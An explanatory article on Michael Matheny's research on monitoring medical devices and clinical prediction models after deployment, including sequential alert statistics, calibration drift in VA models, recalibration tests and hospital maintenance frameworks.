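# Michael Matheny on monitoring and maintaining clinical AI after deployment

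## From medical device surveillance to prediction models, up to 2016

Michael Matheny is an American physician and informatics researcher who studies how to keep statistical and AI models in medicine accurate after hospitals start using them. He directs the Center for Improving the Public's Health through Informatics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where he is also a professor of biomedical informatics, medicine and biostatistics. He spends part of his week seeing patients as a primary care physician for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). His central claim is that a clinical AI model needs monitoring, updating and governance for as long as it is in use. Validation before launch cannot guarantee later performance, because patients, treatments and record-keeping continue to change.

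Matheny's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a degree in chemical engineering and a medical degree from the University of Kentucky, then a residency in internal medicine in Indianapolis. During a medical informatics fellowship in Boston from 2004 to 2007, he earned a master's degree in biomedical informatics at MIT and began one in public health at Harvard. He moved to Vanderbilt and the VA in 2007. In OHDSI's *Collaborator Spotlight*, an interview for an international network of health-data researchers, he lists "medical product active surveillance", which he worked on first, and "algorithm vigilance" among the main subjects of his career.

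### Watching devices already on the market

Trials of a new medical device are often too small to reveal rare complications, and they tend to enrol healthier people than the patients who will later receive it. Regulators accept this because patients may need the device soon, and they rely on later reports of harm to catch what the trials missed. Matheny wrote in his MIT master's thesis, *Development of Statistical Methodologies and Risk Models to Perform Real-Time Safety Monitoring* (2006), that voluntary reporting served this purpose poorly because many events went unreported and the reports varied widely in quality. Interventional cardiology, in which doctors treat narrowed arteries through a catheter, had better data because the field had agreed on a national data dictionary and some states required hospitals to report their procedures electronically.

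Matheny and the cardiologist Frederic Resnic, who supervised the thesis, built a program called DELTA (Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis) to use those records. It takes in data at regular intervals from a clinical registry, a standing database of patients who undergo a given procedure. The user chooses a device or drug to watch, an outcome, the relevant risk factors and a period. DELTA then repeats the analysis as data arrive and sends an email if the outcome becomes too frequent. Matheny said in VUMC News' *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017) that a user could run as many as 50 such studies at once.

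The simplest rule for an alert is a fixed ceiling. The thesis applied one to 2,270 patients who received drug-eluting stents at a Boston hospital. The ceiling, a death rate of 2.07%, was based on 5,863 earlier patients in Michigan, 100 of whom had died. The cumulative death rate in Boston never exceeded the ceiling and ended at 1.19%, although the monthly rate exceeded it twice, with five deaths each time. A fixed ceiling does not account for how ill the patients are, so a hospital that accepts the sickest patients will look dangerous.

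Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, tested a method that corrects for this. They used 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts, with hospitals instead of devices under scrutiny. A prediction model gave each patient a probability *p* of dying within 30 days, calculated from risk factors such as age, diabetes and kidney failure. DELTA kept a running total *T* for each hospital, which started at zero and changed after every operation:

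*T*(new) = *T*(old) + *O* − *s*, where *s* = ln(1 − *p* + *R* × *p*) / ln(*R*)

Here *O* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. *R* is the increase in the odds of death that the team wanted to detect, which they set at 2, a doubling. For a patient with a 2% risk, *s* is about 0.029, so a survival lowers the total by 0.029 and a death raises it by 0.971. The death of a patient with a 20% risk raises it by only 0.737, because that death was less surprising. For the patient with a 2% risk, *s* lies between the expected risk (0.020) and the risk if the odds had doubled (0.039). The total therefore tends to fall at a hospital that performs as expected and rise at one where the odds of death have doubled.

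The total needed to trigger an alert depends on the error rates that users will tolerate. The team accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a true doubling of the odds, which puts the upper limit at ln(0.90/0.05) / ln(2), or about 4.2. The program therefore sends an alert when a hospital's deaths exceed the sum of its deductions by that amount. If the total falls to about −3.2, the program concludes that the odds have not doubled. These limits allow for checking the data after every case, whereas an ordinary significance test repeated that often would eventually raise a false alarm.

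Massachusetts had already published its own findings from a manual review of the records, which identified five instances, at two hospitals, of excess mortality in a given year. DELTA flagged all five and raised one false alert at a third hospital. Its advantage would have been speed, since the public learned of one hospital's first bad year at least two years after the state had collected the data. Matheny and colleagues acknowledged that the test made their method look better than it might in live use, because state reviewers had already cleaned the data.

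Alerts about actual devices also needed checking. *Automated surveillance to detect postprocedure safety signals of approved cardiovascular devices* (Resnic, Gross and colleagues, 2010), with Matheny as last author, followed seven new devices through 74,427 procedures. Three of its 21 analyses produced lasting alerts about a stent and a device for sealing the puncture in an artery. Further analysis confirmed the problem with the stent but not with the sealing device.

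The largest demonstration had a clearer result. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) compared 73,124 recipients of another sealing device, the Mynx, with similar patients who received alternatives. Vascular complications occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx group and 0.8% of the others. The first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring, and a separate sample of 48,992 patients confirmed them. Matheny told VUMC News that speed mattered because manufacturers may begin to alter a device within two or three years, and can then object that late findings concern an older version.

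### The model behind the expected count

The bypass method's alerts depend on the discrimination and calibration of the risk model that produces *p*, a limitation Matheny listed in his thesis.

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates at which outcomes occur. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perioperative risk scores* that the AUC does not measure whether predicted risks are too high or too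 low overall.

A model can rank patients perfectly and still overestimate their risk. In an invented example, five patients receive predicted risks of death of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and only the last one dies. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the predictions add up to 3.5 deaths when only one occurred. If this happens in a thousand such groups, the model predicts 3,500 deaths where 1,000 occur, and its AUC is still 1. Halving every prediction would not change the AUC either. A doctor could still use the model to decide which patient to see first, but its predictions are too high to use when weighing the risk of an operation against its benefit.

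Several measures describe calibration. The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of outcomes by the sum of the predictions; in the example it is 1/3.5, or 0.29, and the ideal is 1. It can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too low for healthy patients and too high for sick ones. A finer check fits a line on the logit scale, where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

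logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A model that doubles every patient's odds has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.69. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Analysts often hold *b* at 1 when they estimate *a*, so that the intercept measures only overall over- or underprediction. A straight line can miss local errors, which the integrated calibration index captures using a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. The index is the average absolute difference between predicted risk and the observed risk estimated by the curve, taken over all patients, and its ideal value is 0.

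Matheny's thesis shows how much a model's performance on discrimination and calibration can differ in real data. He applied seven existing models to 5,216 coronary procedures performed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between 2002 and 2004, after which 71 patients died in hospital. The last column shows the ratio of those 71 deaths to the number each model predicted.

| Model | Years of training data | AUC | Deaths predicted | Observed-to-expected ratio |
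|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 1992 | 1991 | 0.82 | 96.7 | 0.73 |
| New York 1997 | 1991–1994 | 0.88 | 61.6 | 1.15 |
| Cleveland Clinic 1997 | 1993–1994 | 0.88 | 78.8 | 0.90 |
| Northern New England 1999 | 1994–1996 | 0.89 | 56.2 | 1.26 |
| Brigham and Women's 2001 | 1997–1999 | 0.89 | 136.1 | 0.52 |
| Michigan 2001 | 1999–2000 | 0.86 | 61.8 | 1.15 |
| American College of Cardiology 2002 | 1998–2000 | 0.90 | 49.9 | 1.42 |

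All seven models ranked patients well but failed a statistical test of calibration. The hospital's own earlier model overpredicted the most, forecasting nearly twice as many deaths as occurred. Geography cannot explain that failure, and Matheny took it as a sign that a model's performance declines over time. His new model, built from the same 5,216 cases, predicted 70.5 deaths, but he warned against reading much into that because he had no independent patients to test it on.

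That warning concerns validation, the testing of a model on patients other than those used to develop it. Developers commonly set aside a random part of their data as a held-out test set, and a stricter external validation uses patients from another hospital or a later period. In *Evaluation of Support Vector Machine Risk Modeling over Time in Interventional Cardiology*, a paper for an MIT course, Matheny compared a random split with a split by date in 5,383 procedures at the same hospital. With the random split, two of three versions of logistic regression, the standard statistical method in the field, stayed calibrated on the test patients. With the split by date, which tested the model on later patients, all three versions lost calibration while their AUCs held at about 0.9. The dataset included only 78 deaths, so the evidence is thin. Still, it shows a weakness of the ordinary held-out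 test, since a random split mixes early and late patients and so cannot show how the model will perform on next year's patients.

Researchers now call the underlying cause dataset shift, a change over time or between sites in patients, care or record-keeping that makes new data differ from the training data. Heart procedures had changed a great deal, and the thesis mentions better technique, new drugs and new devices, as well as a substantial fall in the risk of death over the previous decade.

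Matheny first responded by looking for a kind of model that would last longer before it needed recalibration. He tried support vector machines, a machine-learning method that separates patients into classes by finding a boundary between them. They were better calibrated than logistic regression on average, though not reliably so. In the thesis, he also began to make his later argument. "Continuous evaluation of model performance is important", he wrote, and he called for research into how often to recalibrate.

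The idea of monitoring an algorithm like a stent is an inference from the early device papers, which do not spell it out. Both tasks compare observed with expected events as cases accumulate, and both need a threshold that balances missed problems against false alarms. However, device surveillance assumes the risk model is accurate and tests whether the device explains the excess deaths, while algorithm monitoring tests whether the predictions have become inaccurate. The comparison alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a hospital with too many deaths and a model that underestimates risk produce the same rising total. In the bypass study, Matheny and colleagues made this confusion less likely by rebuilding their risk model every month from the previous 11 months of data. In hindsight this looks like routine model maintenance, although they presented it only as part of the method.

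### Whose argument it is

Little of this work is Matheny's alone. Resnic led the studies of marketed devices, and Sharon Davis is first author of most of the later papers on how models lose accuracy, including one on predicting kidney injury. Davis was Matheny's doctoral student. According to his CV, he chaired her master's and doctoral thesis committees between 2013 and 2019, then became her mentor when she joined the Vanderbilt faculty. His name on a joint paper is good evidence that he accepts its conclusions, but weaker evidence that he thought of them first or would have worded them the same way.

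The thesis and the course paper reflect his own thinking better, and they show that he was worried about ageing models years before Davis began her doctorate. His talks are also his alone, and his CV lists a 2006 guest lecture at MIT called "Risk Modeling: Calibration, Recalibration, and Remodeling", but the title is weak evidence of what he argued in it.

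## How models lose accuracy, and methods to detect and correct it, 2017 to 2020

The hospital data in Matheny's thesis included too few deaths to show how a model's accuracy changes from year to year. Starting in 2017, Davis, Matheny and colleagues used most of a decade of VA records from hospitals across the United States to study performance drift, the change in a deployed model's accuracy caused by dataset shift, and especially calibration drift. They then developed methods for deciding when to correct a model and how much of it to change.

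### Drift in VA hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues studied patients whose kidneys suddenly began to fail during a hospital stay. Matheny was the last author. The team built seven models from VA admissions in 2003, each with a different method. Some used forms of logistic regression, and others used machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple calculations. The team then tested the unchanged models on admissions from 2004 to 2012.

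According to a summary by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the seven kidney injury models still ranked patients about as well as before, with AUCs of roughly 0.75. Calibration worsened in all seven because they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. This overestimation grew more in the regression models than in the random forest and the neural network.

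Davis's 2017 master's thesis on the same work, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, linked the drift to two changes. Overprediction rose as kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. The links between predictors and outcome also changed as the differences between the seven methods grew. Meanwhile, patients became older, took more medication, and more often had a history of diabetes or cancer. The timing of these changes supports the explanations but doesn't prove them.

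A companion paper, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), did the same analysis for death within 30 days, using models built on 2006 admissions and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again held steady. Here the random forest and neural network were less sensitive to changes in case mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of patient. One form of logistic regression, which uses a penalty to keep the model's coefficients small, was also less sensitive to these changes, and its drift was similar to the random forest's.

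Davis concluded that all models need checks and that regression models need them more often. The kidney paper also argued against relying on annual or biannual updates, because a model can lose accuracy quickly between them.

### What a simple correction does

The kidney study's event rates can illustrate recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities to match recent outcomes without retraining the model. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 7.7% and the true rate falls to 6.2%. For every 1,000 patients the model predicts 77 cases and 62 occur, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81. The simplest remedy adds one constant to every prediction on the logit scale:

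correction = ln(0.062/0.938) − ln(0.077/0.923) ≈ −0.23

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The correction multiplies those odds by about 0.79, which gives a new risk of about 16.5%. A 5% prediction becomes 4%, and the ranking of patients does not change.

This simplification treats all patients as having the average risk, and the constant would need to be somewhat larger in size if their risks vary. It also assumes that the model's average prediction stays at 7.7%, although an older and sicker population could raise it.

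That happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths therefore halved, from 0.73 to 0.37, but the AUC did not systematically decline. One suggested reason is that better care made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

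Adjusting every prediction by a single constant also cannot correct a model when the relationships between predictors and outcome have changed. For example, if hospitals learned to use a kidney-damaging drug more safely, an old model would overestimate risk only in patients who took the drug. Lowering every prediction would make the estimates too low for everyone else. Correcting this kind of error requires a more extensive update, such as refitting, which re-estimates all the model's coefficients from recent data.

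### Choosing the smallest adequate update

Refitting can correct more kinds of error, but with few recent patients, the new coefficients may reflect chance patterns that will not recur. Davis's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, included a test for choosing between no change, correcting the intercept, more flexible recalibration, and refitting the whole model. Davis and Matheny also published the test with colleagues that year.

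An obvious way to choose would be to try each option on recent patients and keep whichever fits them best. Refitting would nearly always win, because it has the most numbers to adjust and can fit the noise in those patients. The Vanderbilt test avoids this by resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of recent patients, with replacement, equal in size to the original group. Some patients will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
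2. Apply each updating option to the sample, then measure its prediction error on the patients left out.
3. Repeat this many times, to see how much the errors vary by chance.
4. Find the option with the lowest error, then choose the simplest one whose error is not clearly worse.

The second step tests each update on patients whose data were not used to fit it, so an update that only fits noise gains no advantage. The last step favours small changes when the evidence for a larger one is weak, which is often the case with a small sample. The comparison requires only predictions and outcomes, so it works for a random forest as well as for a regression model.

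In simulations, the test usually selected an update that matched the problem the team had created. When the population had not changed, it generally selected no update. It selected no update or a modest recalibration when the case mix changed, and an intercept correction when the outcome rate changed. Refitting was the usual choice only when the relationships between predictors and outcome had changed. The selected updates calibrated the model as well as, or better than, more complex updates did.

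The results on two VA models were more mixed. When few recent patients were available, the test selected simpler updates than the models' later performance suggested they needed. This is a drawback of using a conservative test, and it matters most for a small hospital or a rare outcome.

The team also compared the test with two fixed policies, never updating a model and refitting it every year on the most recent data. Under the test, models mostly received occasional recalibration, and their predictions were better calibrated than under either policy. Yearly refitting may have done worse because of overfitting, or because it left errors in place until the next scheduled refit.

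### Detecting drift as outcomes arrive

*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (Davis, Matheny and colleagues, 2020) addresses when to check a model, whereas the updating test covers only how to change it. The paper's detector revises a "dynamic" calibration curve each time a patient's outcome becomes known.

The revision uses stochastic gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after each observation instead of fitting the whole curve again. A simplified version uses the straight calibration line, with intercept *a* and slope *b*. After each patient, the intercept changes as follows:

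*a*(new) = *a*(old) + *η* × (*O* − *q*)

*O* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not, *q* is the risk that the current curve gives for that patient, and *η* is a small step size. Suppose *η* is 0.01, the curve starts at perfect calibration, and 100 patients arrive with predicted risks of 20%. Each patient who has the outcome raises *a* by about 0.008, and each of the others lowers it by about 0.002. The changes cancel if 20 patients have the outcome, but if only 16 do, *a* falls by about 0.04 and the curve begins to show that the model overpredicts. A similar calculation adjusts the slope.

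The distance between a patient's predicted risk and the risk on the current curve is an estimate of the model's calibration error for that patient. The detector examines the sequence of these errors with adaptive windowing (Adwin), which keeps a window of recent errors and divides it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the newer part is higher by more than chance would plausibly explain, the detector reports drift. A smaller difference is enough for an alert when both parts contain many patients, so a large health system can detect slighter drift than a small one.

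Adwin then discards the older part of the window. The remaining patients should mostly date from after the change, so their data are suitable for an update. This addresses the problem of how much history to use for recalibration, since too long a history includes patients from before the change and too short a history gives unstable results. The dissertation presents the detector and the updating test as one process. After the detector raises an alert, the test uses the recent data to select the update.

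Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reported that the drift detection system was highly accurate in various tests on simulated data. Simulations are useful for testing a detector because researchers know exactly when the drift began, which nobody knows in a real hospital. They are weaker evidence of how well the system works when several changes overlap or when staff record outcomes late. This kind of detector also needs patient outcomes, so it cannot assess a model's predictions of 30-day mortality for today's patients until a month later.

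Correcting a model is harder when its predictions lead to successful treatment. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat high-risk patients because of a model's predictions, and the treatment succeeds, some of the predicted events will not happen and the model will appear to overpredict. Recalibrating it would lower the predicted risks of the patients who benefited, and might lead doctors to withhold the treatment that had protected them. The calibration curve alone cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall in underlying risk, so someone has to find out why the outcomes changed before accepting the update.

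### A comparison with simpler rules

If small corrections are so often enough, a hospital might skip a selection test and recalibrate on a schedule. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, found good support for this in one setting. They built a model to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using data from 2,853 American patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, 17.8% of whom died. They tested updating strategies on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, when the death rate was 13.2%.

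The table shows the results of quarterly updates. Each update used only the newest quarter of data, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The exception is the last column, which gives the calibration slope when each update used two years of data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

| Strategy | Updates made | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope | Slope with two years of data |
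|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter gave a Brier score no better than the untouched model's, and its slope of 0.02 means that its predictions were far too extreme. Each refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. One of these was the coefficient for a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, which no patient had in seven of the 24 quarters. Refitting improved a great deal with more data but never outperformed recalibration.

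"Closed testing" also did worse than plain recalibration. The procedure, which Vergouwe and colleagues published in 2017, uses a series of statistical tests to compare candidate updates with the current model. It resembles the Vanderbilt test, but Schnellinger and colleagues cite that test separately and did not run it, so their results do not show how it performs. Jenkins and colleagues had noted in their 2018 review, *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, that researchers had used closed testing only to adapt models to new populations, not to update them regularly over time.

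The two procedures also seem to err in different directions when data are scarce. Closed testing selected refitting in five of its 12 quarterly updates, while the Vanderbilt test tended to select updates that were too simple. The 2021 results are therefore not evidence against the Vanderbilt test and, like that test, they favour small changes. But the test's practical benefit over routine recalibration remains unproven, because the Vanderbilt study compared it only with annual refitting and no updating.

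A selection test may still be worth using. Closed testing needed half as many updates, which could matter if each change to a model requires approval. The transplant study also followed only one model, which ranked patients poorly throughout, and its authors warn that intercept recalibration may not be the best method where patients' characteristics change more. Still, recalibration is the safer default for a hospital with a few hundred relevant patients a quarter. It also requires only past predictions and outcomes, whereas refitting needs each patient's data on every predictor.

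### Drift in the VA's CAN score

Later evidence came from researchers outside Matheny's group, who studied a model already in use across the VA. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days and converts it to a percentile from 0 to 99. Staff use it to help decide who needs extra care. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a version that the VA had trained on 2016 data and deployed in January 2019. The researchers calculated scores for more than five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to those veterans over the next 90 days.

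Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the proportion who were later hospitalized or died (the positive predictive value) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. This meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives, or veterans marked as high-risk who had neither outcome. The AUC stayed stable, as in the earlier VA studies, but calibration was poor among the patients with the highest predicted risks. The average prediction was 3.7% in both the first and the last year, while the outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the observed-to-expected ratio ended at about 0.8, close to that in the kidney example.

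The falling outcome rate accounts for nearly all the decline in positive predictive value. A percentile cutoff flags the same share of veterans every year, however many are at risk. In both 2016 and 2020, the top tenth included about 48% of the veterans who had an outcome. With that 48% held constant, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 14.4%.

Recalibration that lowered every veteran's predicted risk by the same factor would leave the same people in the top tenth, and Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that recalibrating the raw probabilities may not help a percentile score. Raising the cutoff would reduce false positives but would miss more veterans who need help. Retraining might improve the ranking itself.

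The study associates the drift mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans made fewer in-person visits and had fewer laboratory tests. The dates only partly support this explanation. Positive predictive value fell from about 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. The 90-day follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to affect American hospitals. Something else probably contributed to most of the decline, but the study does not identify it.

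The drift also affected a measure of the quality of care. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. That share barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020, but false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who received the care. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so these visits were not necessarily wasted. He worried that a stable figure could mislead policymakers when the group it described had changed. He suggested also monitoring a model's inputs, such as the share of missing laboratory results, because they can reveal a change before the outcomes are known.

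## From one-time validation to continuing maintenance, 2019 to 2024

Alongside their statistical work on drift, Matheny and his co-authors argued from 2019 that hospitals owe it to patients to maintain the models they use.

An early version of the argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care: The Hope, the Hype, the Promise, the Peril*, which Matheny co-edited. The National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, published it in 2019 and reissued it in 2022. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* (Fihn, Saria and colleagues, 2022), a chapter Matheny co-wrote with seven others, explains how a model can fail when nobody has altered it. If doctors order a blood lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a model trained on their records may learn that the order itself predicts sepsis, whatever the result. If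 the hospital later makes the test routine, the model will raise false alarms about patients whose doctors suspected nothing.

The chapter recommends that hospitals monitor more than accuracy. Its basic unit is the "prediction–action pair", a prediction joined to a specific intervention that improves outcomes. It therefore recommends also recording how often staff use a tool, how often and why they override it, patient outcomes, and user complaints. In one very large health system, more than 7,000 primary care clinicians received weekly risk estimates from models with AUCs of at least 0.85, but only about 15% regularly looked at them, a problem that checking the AUC would not have revealed.

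Fihn and colleagues would monitor a tool more closely when the decision is more dangerous, and when clinicians have less chance to notice a mistake. They accept that hospitals may trust a model nobody can fully explain if it is highly accurate and surveillance continues. The chapter covers upkeep only briefly. They recommend standard, preferably automated processes, but leave open how often to update a model and how to manage many models.

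Van Calster and colleagues, who work in Belgium and the Netherlands, reached a similar position independently. They argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement practices differ between places and both change over time. One of their examples is a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, but the plausible range for a new setting ran from 0.23 to 1.89, meaning the model might predict four times as many deaths as occurred or only about half.

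In another example, a model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78, but much of its apparent performance came from the circumstances of the scan. When the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics whose scans also matched on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The practical advice is to treat each validation study as a snapshot, test a model locally before using it, and keep monitoring it. This is more modest than "never validated", which, taken literally, sets a standard that no model could meet. The argument is independent of Matheny's group, but one of the two main examples of change over time is Davis's kidney injury study, which came from that group.

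### Who maintains a model, and how

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) moved from the general case for maintenance to a list of practical problems. They began with two models running live at Vanderbilt because most studies of drift had used research datasets.

One model, LACE+, estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Its observed-to-expected ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall in the last year of the study. This could mean Vanderbilt was preventing readmissions or the model was losing calibration.

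The other, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Its team tracked the number needed to screen, the number of flagged patients staff must assess to find one who has the outcome. The monthly median was 19 in the first year but 136 from February 2021, which corresponds to a fall in positive predictive value from about 5% to 0.7%. Vanderbilt had extended the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original population the median was only 22, so the change came mostly from that extension. The team describes the results as performance drift, but they are better evidence that a monitoring team needs to know which patients a model covers.

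Davis and colleagues write that health systems have a "right and duty" to monitor every model they use, whoever built it. Whether a health system can repair a model depends on who owns it. A hospital can retrain its own model, but a commercial licence may forbid even recalibration, and the vendor may not have documented its training methods. Some owners publish regular updates. The American College of Surgeons, for example, revises its surgical risk models twice a year and announces changes in a banner on its online calculator. A hospital that finds drift between updates may only be able to pause the tool.

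Whether to maintain a model for each hospital or for a group of hospitals depends on the model's purpose. If doctors use its predictions to treat individual patients, the model should be accurate for patients at their hospital. If a health system uses them to compare hospitals, it should maintain one model for the whole group, so that differences between a hospital's actual and predicted outcomes can help it assess that hospital's care. Small hospitals may have too few patients to distinguish drift from chance, and the paper suggests they might pool data through regional networks that already exchange records.

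Hospitals must also decide how much drift justifies action. With enough patients, a statistical test can detect a change too small to affect anyone's care. Errors matter most near the risk level at which a doctor would choose a different treatment, but the field had no agreed way to set acceptable limits. Matheny and his coauthors also acknowledge that updating tests, including their own, can select the best available update without showing that the updated model is good enough to use. Another open problem is fairness drift, in which a model's performance changes more for some groups of patients than for others.

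### What a drifting benchmark does locally

A model used to compare hospitals can give all of them misleading results if its owner doesn't maintain it. Davis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model*, studied a VA model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. The team, with Matheny as last author, followed 90,295 procedures over the six years after the model's development and compared three maintenance policies.

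| Policy | Updates | National observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | None | 0.75 |
| Retrain every year | 5 retrainings | 0.94 |
| Monitor, and update when needed | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 |

The original model predicted too many injuries, so most of the VA's 18 regions appeared to have fewer than expected. Under both updating policies, 16 regions performed as expected and two did increasingly badly. To see how the original model could hide poor performance, suppose a region has 90 injuries when an accurate model predicts 75, a ratio of observed to predicted injuries of 1.2. A model that overpredicted by as much as the original did nationally would predict 100, a ratio of 0.9, so the region would seem to be doing well despite having 20% too many injuries.

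Monitoring gave better calibration than annual retraining and needed fewer updates. As in the group's earlier comparison, however, Davis and colleagues did not test routine recalibration. An updated benchmark also compares each region only with current national practice, so if care became worse everywhere, the benchmark would not show the decline.

### Four kinds of maintenance

In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024), Davis, Embí and Matheny combined these ideas into a framework for health systems. They used Embí's term "algorithmovigilance", which means monitoring algorithms in health care for harm, much as regulators monitor drugs. They wrote that "our work cannot end when we turn a model on", and their case for this is partly ethical. Hospitals ask patients and clinicians to rely on these tools, so hospitals must make sure the tools continue to perform as promised.

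Preventive maintenance begins during development. Data scientists, working with clinicians who know how the hospital will use the model, choose predictors and training methods that are less sensitive to change. In the lactate example, they could design the model not to depend on who receives the test. They could also use a model that learns continuously from new patients. If these choices worked, the model would need less repair later. But methods for building stable models are still developing, no design can withstand every change, and a model that keeps learning needs checks that it has not learned something wrong.

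Preemptive maintenance deals with foreseeable changes. If a hospital plans to replace its diagnosis codes, a team of clinicians, informaticians and IT staff can connect the model to the new codes before the switch. One such effort can protect many models. This work requires experts to follow developments in both software and medicine, and a reliable record of which models depend on which data. Some corrections must still wait until the new system has data on enough patients.

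Responsive maintenance relies on automated monitoring of a model's performance and inputs. The Vanderbilt drift detector and updating test are tools for this approach. It can catch unannounced changes, such as a gradual fall in the rate of kidney injury. Data scientists usually lead the work with clinical colleagues, and automation lets them concentrate on the models that most need attention. However, the system may react to trivial changes, needs time to collect data, and may not restore acceptable performance. It also cannot redesign a model without help from the model's users.

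Reactive maintenance starts when a user reports a problem. Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff investigate, then repair the model or switch it off. Users can notice problems that an accuracy monitor misses, such as a prediction that now arrives too late to affect a decision. They can also catch sudden failures that others missed, such as a data field left disconnected after a software update.

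Complaints are still the last resort in the framework, because patients may already have received poor care by the time anyone complains. Reporting adds work for busy clinicians, who may not know that a model produced the number on their screen. Clinicians who have seen a model fail may not trust the repaired version. Gradual drift is also hard for them to notice, because a doctor who sees a prediction of 20% when the true risk is 16.5% cannot tell from one patient that it is wrong.

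The framework is a proposal, with no new data and no test of whether the four approaches work better together. Its claim that hospitals had long relied on complaints fits other accounts. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, found that most of the institutions it covered used ad hoc methods, and one informatics leader recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection.

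### Sepsis alerts in the early pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial tool. It had to rely on complaints from nurses, who reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) mention the pause in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, citing an earlier letter by Finlayson and colleagues, but they studied whether alerts had increased across four health systems, including Michigan's.

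Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain part of this rise, since they removed healthier patients from the wards. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the rise must reflect sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both.

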